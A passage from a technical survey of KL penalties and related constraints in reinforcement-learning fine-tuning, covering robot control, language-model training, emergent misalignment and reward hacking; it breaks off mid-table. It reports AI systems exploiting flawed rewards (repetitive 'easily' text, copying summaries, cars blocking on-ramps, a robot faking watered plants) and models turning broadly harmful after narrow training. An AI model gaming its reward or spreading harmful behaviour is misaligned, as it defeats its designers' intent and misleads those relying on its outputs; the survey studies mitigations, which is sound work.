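A designer can also keep the prior without any penalty. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents ResFiT, a method that adds a small learned correction to the actions of a frozen policy learned from demonstrations. The designer limits the size of the correction. The method doesn't use the prior's probabilities, so it also works with policies for which they are hard to compute.

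Ankile and colleagues trained a two-armed humanoid with five-fingered hands, using only a reward of 1 for success. Its success rate at picking up a woolly ball and placing it in a box rose from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot data. Its success rate at passing a package from one hand to the other rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts. They compared the old and new policies from the same starting positions, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running.

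The frozen policy gave training a starting point and also limited how aggressively the robot moved. Policies trained without it learned movements that were faster but more aggressive, which Ankile and colleagues judged unsuitable for real robots. A success label does not specify how roughly the robot may handle things, but a policy that makes only small corrections to a demonstrator's movements has less room for rough handling.

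Unlike a KL penalty, a limit on corrections does not penalise those that stay within it, so the learner has no incentive to undo a correction that brings no reward. A correction of 1 millimetre at each of 20 steps a second could move a hand 20 centimetres off course in ten seconds, unless the frozen policy steered it back. A KL penalty would apply at every step of that drift. The limit also rules out larger corrections however much reward they would bring, whereas a KL penalty usually allows them if the reward is large enough. Ankile and colleagues accept that their method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies.

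An earlier method that used learned corrections failed on Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task, but the failure may have more to do with how the method learned from rare rewards than with how it kept the prior. Xu and colleagues blame its single-step actions, which make it hard to trace a success back through hundreds of steps. ResFiT also corrects one step at a time, but it estimates value from three steps of reward at once and takes half of every training batch from successful demonstrations.

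## Language models: what the starting model adds to the reward

A language model learns most of what it can do before anyone rewards it. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) reports more than 32 trillion tokens for the first stage of training. By contrast, Ziegler and colleagues changed a model's writing style with 5,000 human judgements, in each of which a person chose the best of four continuations. Each choice conveys at most 2 bits, so all 5,000 convey at most 1.25 kilobytes, less than a page of plain text. Nearly everything else in the finished policy has to come from the starting model.

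### From text to a penalised policy

Developers usually build the prior in two stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it to imitate example replies to requests. They freeze the result as the prior, π0, and train a copy of it with a reward. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the frozen model contributes fluency, the habit of following instructions, and information about which responses are reasonable.

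The reward comes either from a reward model trained on people's choices or from a program, which might compare a final answer with the known solution or run tests on code. Either way, the learner writes a reply y to a prompt x and receives

r(x,y) − β · Σ ln[π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π0(y_t | x, earlier tokens)],

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t. If the learner gives a probability of one half to a word that the prior would have chosen once in 1,000 times, that word alone adds ln 500, or 6.2 nats. At β = 0.1, it has to earn 0.62 units of reward to be worth using.

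### What the reward leaves out

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the "most positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a book. The instructions did not mention grammar or relevance to the passage. In a preliminary test, they replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on product reviews, and trained the model to maximise the classifier's score without a KL penalty. The model continued three passages, about a woman's love for a man, a quarrel and an exploded aircraft, with the same string of words, which ended in "easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text as 99.97% likely to be positive.

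The classifier scored only sentiment, so the model's output lost grammar, relevance and variety. An entropy bonus did not restore them, because it pulls the model toward the uniform policy, which contains no information about language. With the bonus, the model produced a slightly more varied jumble of words and reached the same average score.

The model fine-tuned on human judgements with a KL penalty wrote ordinary prose. Labellers preferred its continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

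The choice of starting model also made a large difference when Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise. They collected 60,000 labels for each run. One run started from the pretrained model, and another from a model that had also learned to imitate human-written summaries.

| | Start: pretrained model | Start: imitates human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Copied whole sentences, Reddit posts | 71% | 6% |
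| Copied whole sentences, news articles | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit posts | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news articles | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. They preferred the copying model's summaries 80% of the time for Reddit posts and 74% for news. Both models could therefore have copied and earned more approval, but only one did so fully. The other kept more of the human summarisers' habit of rephrasing, and it often rephrased inaccurately. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each run's reward model learned partly from that run's own summaries.

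### The reversed reward

In another of their runs, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write natural language with the worst possible ratings. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers discovered the problem only after training had finished.

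This account makes sense if the bug reversed the sign of the whole quantity the learner maximises, including the KL penalty, and then reversed the penalty again. The learner would then have maximised −r − β·KL, which produces fluent text with bad ratings because the penalty works normally while the reward has the wrong sign. If both terms had simply changed sign, as the account could be misread to say, the learner would have maximised −r + β·KL, which rewards moving away from the prior and leads to gibberish.

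With the reward reversed, the optimal policy is proportional to π0·exp(−r/β). The model wrote in the style of the prior, but about subjects the reversed reward favoured. Keeping it close to ordinary language did not keep its content acceptable, because the prior had learned from books that included some explicit passages.

Even a fairly tight limit on divergence allows such a shift. If a share p of the prior's continuations are of some kind, a policy that writes only that kind, with the same relative probabilities as the prior, has a divergence of ln(1/p) from the prior. The target in the sentiment task was 10 nats, which is enough for a policy to write only a kind of text that the prior produces once in 22,000 continuations.

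The labellers' ratings were accurate throughout. Because the sign was reversed, each low rating for an explicit passage made the model more likely to write another. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

### Dropping the penalty

When a program can check the answer, many developers now train without a KL penalty. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training models to reason at length before answering. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, whereas training on human preferences is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far.

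In principle, a model can learn to answer correctly while staying close to the starting model. If the starting model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, discarding the failures gives a policy that always solves it. The KL divergence of that policy from the starting model is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the replies are. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired share of correct answers and calculating β from it. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β), so raising the share from 1% to 95% requires a β of about 0.13, which is around a hundred times larger than common settings.

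Besides filtering the model's attempts, real training changes their wording, layout and length. Over thousands of tokens, these changes can add far more divergence than the improvement in accuracy requires, and the KL penalty applies to all of them, whether or not they help. The DAPO paper's argument is therefore more convincing as a description of how networks learn than as a claim about what the task requires.

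*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studies unusually long training runs on reasoning tasks, finds instead that a KL penalty helps. As training continues, the model's choices can become less varied until it stops exploring. DAPO's other techniques and a higher sampling temperature slowed this loss of variety, but a KL penalty was more effective and more stable. The paper also credits the penalty with reducing overfitting to misleading reward signals.

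The penalty eventually dominated the objective, and the model almost stopped changing. The solution was reference resets, which Ackermann and colleagues tested with rewards learned from preferences. They found that resets also worked better than keeping the original prior and gradually lowering β. But like a penalty toward the latest policy, a reset cannot restore task information that the learner has already lost.

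*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty in its training objective but reports that the best strength varies by domain. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results.

### Practice in 2026

Among developers who publish their methods, some now run reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" in the stage that trained the model on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. Lambert reports that the published methods for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, also use no KL penalty and no reference policy. He expects the penalty to play a smaller role as automatic checks replace reward models, because checks are much harder to exploit.

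The prior's information has not become unnecessary, though. The GLM-5 developers found that training on one objective after another can gradually erode earlier skills. They therefore ended with a stage called on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes replies and a teacher model scores each token. The teachers are the final models from earlier stages, and each one supplies prompts from its own training. For each token, the learner receives

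ln[π_teacher(y_t) / π(y_t)].

This is the same log-ratio as in the KL penalty, with the teacher as the prior and no task reward. The developers let the learner move freely during training, then pulled it toward several earlier versions of itself. As with the penalty in some of the driving systems, each token's score leaves out its effect on later tokens.

DeepSeek-V4's training changed in a similar way. Its predecessor's training ended with a single reinforcement learning stage that mixed reasoning, tool use and general conversation. The new training process still uses GRPO to train specialist models, but replaces the mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation.

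Developers have also written more of what the prior contributes into the reward, including some qualities for which Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewards staying in one language, penalises length, and scores open-ended replies against a separate list of criteria for each prompt. GLM-5's reward for general conversation covers factual errors, failures to follow instructions and clumsy language. Its developers also show the model replies written by human experts, because training on model-written text alone tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose.

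### Does a fuller reward make the penalty less useful?

If the penalty mainly supplies missing information, it should matter less as the reward covers more of the task. Test scores mostly fit this prediction. In the school mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a KL penalty helped greatly when another model judged the answers but did not help when a fixed rule checked them. *AGPO* (2026) tested small KL coefficients on five sets of harder mathematics problems, also with automatic checks. The table shows the average results.

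| β | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.0005 | 43.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.001 | 42.5% | 77.0% |

The differences are small, but training without a penalty gave the best single-attempt results on all five sets. The paper attributes this partly to its method, which learns mainly from wrong answers and so depends less on a KL penalty than GRPO does. It also reports that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training without a penalty.

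These results could reflect either how much of the task the reward covers or how hard the reward is to fool. A rule that checks the final answer covers more of what the designer wants than a reward for cheerful prose does, and it is harder to fool than a model acting as judge. The judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment gave high scores to wrong answers, so the penalty was protecting against a misspecified reward, not filling in an incomplete one. Lambert's argument that checks are harder to exploit is also about misspecification. A test to separate the two explanations would vary how much of the task the reward covers while keeping its errors the same.

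Besides a correct answer, people may also want a reasoning model to give several different solutions, or reasoning they can follow. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on right-or-wrong rewards improved single attempts but reduced the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts, sometimes to below the starting model's level. A KL penalty of the usual size may not prevent this, since the coefficients in the AGPO test made almost no difference to the 256-attempt results.

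*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines whether a weaker model can follow a stronger model's reasoning. The weaker model, called the junior, is a frozen copy of the stronger one from before reinforcement learning. An ordinary KL penalty therefore pulls the stronger model toward the junior. At the default coefficient of 0.001, the penalty preserved the stronger model's ability but made its reasoning no easier for the junior to follow or continue. At 0.1, the text was much more predictable to the junior, but the stronger model's accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. When one model took over from the other, accuracy was the lowest of all the methods compared.

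Predictable text is not necessarily useful to the junior model. The penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities. The paper's method instead has them write solutions together and share a reward for the result, which makes the missing requirement part of the training task.

A reliable check on the answer makes the penalty less useful for getting right answers but does not reduce its other benefits. A test that only counts right answers cannot detect the loss of those benefits. A fixed penalty may still be a poor way to preserve them. In experiments on dialogue and code, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) has the reference model make minimal corrections to the learner's current output and trains the learner toward the corrected version. The constraint is therefore strong when the output gets worse and weak when it needs no correction. Models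 trained this way earned higher rewards than models trained with a fixed penalty and remained stable far from the starting model, though a higher reward is weak evidence about anything the reward omits.

### Narrow training that spreads

Incomplete feedback can also affect behaviour outside the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, can also follow from training on bad advice in a single field, such as medicine. The examples do not indicate how the model should behave elsewhere, so they fit both a model that gives bad advice only about medicine and one that gives bad advice about everything.

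Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty toward the original model keeps the behaviour from spreading. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on four sets of subtly harmful replies. The training was supervised, meaning that the model imitated fixed examples, and the penalty coefficient was 0.1. Another language model judged the trained model's replies to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data. The table shows the share of replies that were coherent but harmful.

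| Training data | General questions, no penalty → penalty | Trained field, no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty prevented about nine-tenths of the spread beyond the trained field, but it also reduced what the model learned within that field by between a third and three-fifths. Kaczér and colleagues treat this reduction as a drawback even when the lesson is harmful, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants its customers to be able to teach a model unusual behaviour in one area. Each figure comes from a single run.

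The penalty probably reduced learning because Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence only on the training examples. A model that is harmful only about medicine can answer a medical question the same way as one that is harmful about everything, so both receive the same penalty. The penalty can therefore limit the spread of harmful behaviour only by limiting changes to the network that affect both medical and unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. Narrow training shifted the models' internal activity in similar ways on training questions and unrelated ones, and the original model's activity on a question helped predict how harmful the answer would be after training.

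Kaczér and colleagues also measured the penalty's effect on harmless tasks. One was arithmetic with the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Another was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, usual meanings | 41% | 37% | 48% |
| Arithmetic, swapped meanings (three versions) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
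| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 42% | 45% |
| School mathematics, trained with GRPO | 66% | 91% | 88% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators, but it learned the Faroese task slightly better than it did without the penalty. The prior's certainty probably explains the difference. The original model is nearly sure what a plus sign means, so every correct answer in the swapped version required a very improbable token. In the Faroese task, the answers are phrases from the passage, and the model may have been unsure which phrase to choose. A coefficient that is harmless for most customers could therefore make a few unusual tasks impossible to learn.

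Adding examples of good behaviour from other fields worked better. Kaczér and colleagues chose ordinary replies to which the original model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% more data in this way cut harmful replies to general questions by 94% on average, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour as well as before. Because these examples show what to do outside the trained field, they separate the two models that the penalty could not distinguish.

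The protection may also be temporary. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that the harmful behaviour spread after only a little further training without the penalty. They explain that general misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and requires smaller changes to the network, so training tends to drift toward it once the penalty is removed.

### Staying close without a penalty

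Most of those experiments used supervised training, which pulls a model toward its examples however far they are from its usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from replies it has just written. A reply the model never writes cannot receive a reward, so training mostly makes some of its existing behaviours more common. GRPO compares each reply's reward with the average for all replies sampled for the same prompt, so learning from a prompt also stops once those replies all receive the same reward.

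Lambert summarises several studies of this effect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, on-policy learning tends to find ones with a small KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot of its earlier skills. When they tested the possible causes separately, training on the model's own replies accounted for the whole difference from supervised training, and learning from wrong answers as well as right ones had no visible effect.

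Chu and colleagues tested for a related benefit on a visual navigation task. They trained models with directions such as "north", then tested them with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training cut it to 1.3%.

These comparisons show that on-policy learning keeps a model closer to the starting model than supervised training does, but they don't show that it stays close. The DAPO paper reports large divergence over long training, and the GLM-5 developers needed a separate stage to recover lost skills. In one run that Lambert shows, with β = 0 and about a million sampled replies, the divergence rose and then fluctuated without settling.

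Staying close to the prior also doesn't guarantee keeping its odds between equally good outcomes. In the earlier lander example, the prior lands on 50% of flights, hovers on 10% and crashes on 40%, and the supervisor objects only to crashes. Suppose the learner has an adjustable score for each outcome, chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and follows the plain gradient of the reward. The scores for landing and hovering then rise in proportion to how often each occurs, so landing gains more even though both earn the same reward. When crashes have fallen to 4%, the odds of landing against hovering have grown from 5:1 to about 17:1.

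That policy diverges from the prior by 0.41 nats. The closest policy with the same crash rate keeps the 5:1 odds and diverges by 0.36 nats, so the learner has more than tripled the odds while staying close to the prior. This helps the lander because the more common outcome is also the better one. But in a model that should offer several different solutions, the same process removes the rarer ones.

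A KL penalty toward the fixed prior would pull the odds back, but only if it were strong enough. At a coefficient of 0.001, the difference between these two policies changes the penalty by about 0.00005 units of reward. A coefficient that small can still restrain a model that has drifted by hundreds of nats over a long reply, but it does very little to preserve the prior's odds among equally rewarded answers. Developers who remove the penalty therefore lose little of that information.

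## When the reward is wrong, not only incomplete

A KL penalty can also limit the damage when the reward is wrong. A reward model usually learns from human judgements of text that the prior policy wrote, so it is most reliable on similar text. A policy that stays near the prior therefore produces text that the reward model can score more reliably. The amount of protection depends on how large the reward's rarest errors are and on how the penalty measures closeness to the prior.

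### Why reward models disagree far from their data

Suppose a reward model scores a reply by adding up weighted features. One feature is accuracy, which varies widely among the prior's replies. Another is the share of the text that is stray brackets, which hardly varies (its standard deviation is 0.01). If two models are identical except that their weights on brackets differ by 10, their scores differ by about 0.1 on typical replies, so they fit the human judgements almost equally well. On a reply full of brackets, where the feature equals 1, their scores differ by 10.

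*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives the general rule for reward models of this form. Of the weightings that nearly agree on the starting model's outputs, the most pessimistic one lowers a reply's score in proportion to the reply's distance from those outputs. This distance measures the change in each feature relative to how much that feature usually varies, so a small change in brackets counts as much as a large change in accuracy.

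A KL penalty is a rough substitute for this distance, because replies full of brackets are rare under the prior. But the penalty measures how rare a reply is, not how uncertain its score is. Two equally rare replies get the same penalty, even if every plausible reward model gives the first a similar score and their scores for the second vary widely.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the uncertainty into the KL-penalised objective directly. They replace the single reward for a reply with a range of plausible rewards, and the pessimistic version of the objective then uses

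−β·ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the plausible rewards. If three reward models score a reply 2, 1 and −1, this formula gives 0.59 at β = 10, −0.07 at β = 1 and −0.89 at β = 0.1. It approaches the average score when β is large and the lowest score when β is near zero. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. Earlier work on groups of reward models had used these three rules separately. None of them helps if all the models share the same error.

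If the reward were off by at most ζ on every possible reply, the penalty would limit the harm from optimising it. By the single-choice formula, the true penalised objective would fall by at most ζ²/(2β), which is 0.05 when both ζ and β are 0.1. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees under a similar limit on the error everywhere, for learners that estimate the reward as they go. Testing a reward model only on the prior's outputs does not establish such a limit for every possible reply.

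### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens without that limit. They split the reward into the true value V and an error X, and ask how quickly large errors become rare under the prior. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

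Suppose the probability under the prior that a reply's reward exceeds t is 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in a light-tailed one. A policy copies the prior almost all the time, but raises the probability of a reward above t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
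| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed one. The heavy-tailed policy achieves its gain with almost no divergence from the prior by producing extreme replies less often but making them more extreme. The same change never reduces the divergence in the light-tailed case, because such replies are too improbable under the prior. A gain of 10 there requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

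Kwa and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any heavy-tailed reward, any target for the average reward and any limit on divergence, however small. The penalised objective then has no maximum at any β, because the total Z in the single-choice formula is infinite. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence has almost the same true value as the prior, so the average reward can grow without limit while the user gains almost nothing. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

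The policy in the last row would be hard to detect from samples, since it copies the prior on 99,999 replies out of 100,000. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same result, a reader objected that training would have to find the extreme rewards first, and that such large outliers are easy to spot. The post had called detection "impossible" and now calls it "difficult". The concern that remained in that exchange was about future training methods that optimise out of human sight.

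Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of the true value. The optimal policy multiplies the prior by exp[(V + X)/β], which separates into one factor for V and one for X, so the true value shifts as it would if the reward had no error. If V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its average rises by 1 at β = 1 and by 10 at β = 0.1. The error rises as well, and if its variance is three times that of V, it accounts for three quarters of the divergence without reducing the gain in V. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the true value can grow without limit as β approaches 0, provided it has no upper bound.

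It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of V. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V again has a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of V, but it has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. A reward above 6 can come from a reply that is truly worth more than 6, which happens about once in a billion replies, or from a mediocre reply with a large error, which happens about once in 800. The average true value therefore levels off as the selected rewards get higher. The limit is 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the highest rewards come mostly from replies whose true value is just below 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of some kind explains why true quality eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, even though reward models do not seem to have heavy tails.

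### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of the reward distribution for two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, which means light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They examined the scores for the whole reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about its error.

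Random samples reveal little about very rare outputs, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24 but had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama diverges by 13.35 nats and gains only about 0.026 in reward. The paper prints the gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019. Its stated result of 0.0257 is correct only if Llama's average reward is −0.3329, so the printed formula is probably missing a minus sign. A policy that wrote only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's replies, ranked by reward, would also diverge by 13.35 nats but gain far more.

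This sequence could still be worth writing under a very weak penalty. A policy that always wrote it would diverge from the prior by about 1,340 nats and gain 2.57 in reward, so it would score higher than the unchanged prior if β were below about 0.002. Some developers use a β of 0.001.

The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it cannot rule out larger errors. Kwa and colleagues also stress that their low-divergence policies are only one way to get a high score, and that training might instead move far from the prior and improve the true value as it does so. They think failure is more likely if a designer holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then increase its reward by making rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary outputs get worse.

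### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward cannot fail in this way. By a standard inequality, a policy can gain at most the range of the reward times √(KL/2). With the emergency stop, a run earns either −1 or 0, so the range is 1, and a policy that diverges by 0.0003 nats over a whole run can raise its average return by at most about 0.012. A supervisor who presses the button for bad reasons can still mislead the learner, but no single mistaken press can outweigh everything else.

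A bounded reward can still be wrong. The earlier reward that overrated a rare kind of reply was bounded, and under a weak penalty the policy still came to write mostly that kind. Capping a reward can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer caps the reward, the agent has no incentive to limit the size of an extreme loss.

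### Small changes in actions, large changes in outcomes

In tasks with many steps, a policy can also go wrong while its action probabilities stay close to the prior's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from why designers choose a reward. Average speed, for example, seems a reasonable reward for a traffic controller because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in normal traffic. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the prior visits. They say reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the prior earned.

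In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. When these cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Average speed had correlated with the intended objective in ordinary traffic, but the correlation did not hold in situations that human drivers almost never create.

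A KL penalty on actions may not prevent this, because one unusual action can have lasting effects. Suppose the prior turns onto a side road on one run in 1,000 and stays there, while the learner always turns. The turn adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence only once. If the proxy reward is 0.01 higher per step on the side road, the learner gains 100 in proxy reward over the next 10,000 steps, however bad the side road really is. To prevent the turn, β would have to exceed about 14, which would also block most useful changes.

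A penalty on occupancy measures instead compares where the two policies spend their time. The learner spends nearly all its time where the prior spends about a thousandth of its time, so the divergence is again about 6.9 nats, but it is now weighed against the average reward per step. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69 and the gain is 0.01, so the learner does better to stay on the main road.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a gradual version of the same problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The proxy emphasised the cost of insulin, so the learner gave slightly less at each step. Its doses looked much like the prior's, but the patient's glucose eventually moved far outside the healthy range. They also proved that, for any penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities, there is a task in which a policy does better than the prior on the penalised objective but worse on the true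 reward.

For occupancy measures they can guarantee more. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the prior, and let g be the learner's gain in proxy reward. Its gain in true reward is then at least

(1/r)·[g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. It equals the ratio of the learner's share of time to the prior's for each state-action pair, averaged over the learner's own time, minus 1. The square root limits how much of g can come from the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. With r = 0.3 and the same χ² and g, the formula gives a negative number, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

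The guarantee applies only if the prior sometimes visits every state-action pair that the learner visits, so it does not cover a good strategy that is entirely new. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound is never positive.

They tested the penalties in the traffic and insulin tasks and two other simulated tasks. In one, the policy set lockdown rules in a pandemic, and the proxy ignored political costs. In the other, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

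| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, unchanged | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty, including the ordinary one on actions, prevented the worst failures. Penalising occupancy instead of actions helped most in the insulin task, where the KL penalty on actions did not improve on the prior. In the traffic task the advantage was small, and the χ² penalty on state occupancy alone did worse than the penalty on actions. In the pandemic task, all the penalised policies did far worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

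These are best-case results, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each method's coefficient by the true reward it achieved, which a designer normally cannot observe. Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute. A separate network must be trained to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the prior's, and its output is used to estimate the ratio between the two distributions.

For a language model that writes a single reply, the two kinds of KL penalty are equivalent. Each partial text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, so the token probabilities determine which states the model reaches. The penalties differ when a model uses tools or talks with a person, because different actions can then lead to the same situation and chance also affects which situations arise.

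### Chi-squared penalties

Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence between occupancy measures has the same weakness with heavy tails. This is because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. If the learner makes a reply 10,000 times as likely as the prior did, that reply contributes 9.2 to the average in the KL divergence, but 9,999 in the chi-squared divergence.

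In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raised the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million. A policy's expected reward can exceed the prior's by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward under the prior. If the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite, this protection disappears too. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests another remedy, which is to cap the ratio of each action's probability under the policy to its probability under the prior.

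With a chi-squared penalty, as with the KL penalty, the optimal ratio of each outcome's probability to its prior probability depends only on its reward when there is a single choice, so outcomes with equal reward usefully keep their prior odds. But the ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the example of the overrated reply, which the prior writes once in 1,000 times, the reply's share rises to 96% under the KL penalty at β = 0.1, but only to 0.6% under a chi-squared penalty of β·χ² with the same β. The policy can still move easily toward common outcomes. If the better replies make up half of the prior's output and score 1 unit higher than the rest, the policy writes only those. Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty holds back a rare reply even when its high score is correct.

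*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains why a chi-squared penalty suits errors in a learned reward. If the typical error on the training data is ε, the average error on another policy's outputs can be as large as ε·√(1 + χ²), which is 1 when ε is 0.1 and χ² is 99. The chi-squared penalty grows fast enough to offset this error, leaving a loss of roughly ε²/β from overrated outputs. The KL divergence can be far smaller than the chi-squared divergence, so a KL penalty may be too small to offset the error.

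In experiments with language models, the benefit was smaller than expected from the theory. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The true score was 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the KL and chi-squared scores is smaller than the spread between the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less.

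Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and optimise for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a slightly different chi-squared penalty and a tighter guarantee. In the example with r = 0.8, the minimum true gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46. In their tests, the method beat Laidlaw and colleagues' method in the worst case and was competitive on true reward. The true-reward result is more informative, because the method optimises the worst case directly. They also found that the original system's ratio-estimating network was undertrained, and that more training kept policies away from states the prior never visited.

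### Pessimistic rewards

A designer can also correct the reward itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons. They then repeatedly draw several replies from the starting model, pick the one the reward model scores highest, and adjust the reward model to lower that reply's score relative to the scores of a reference policy's replies. The adjusted model must still predict the human comparisons well, so it can lower a score freely only where those comparisons leave the score uncertain.

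The method, called PET, was tested on summarising Reddit posts with a model of about one billion parameters. Another language model judged these summaries against ones written by people.

| Reward model | Win rate, KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate, no penalty | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
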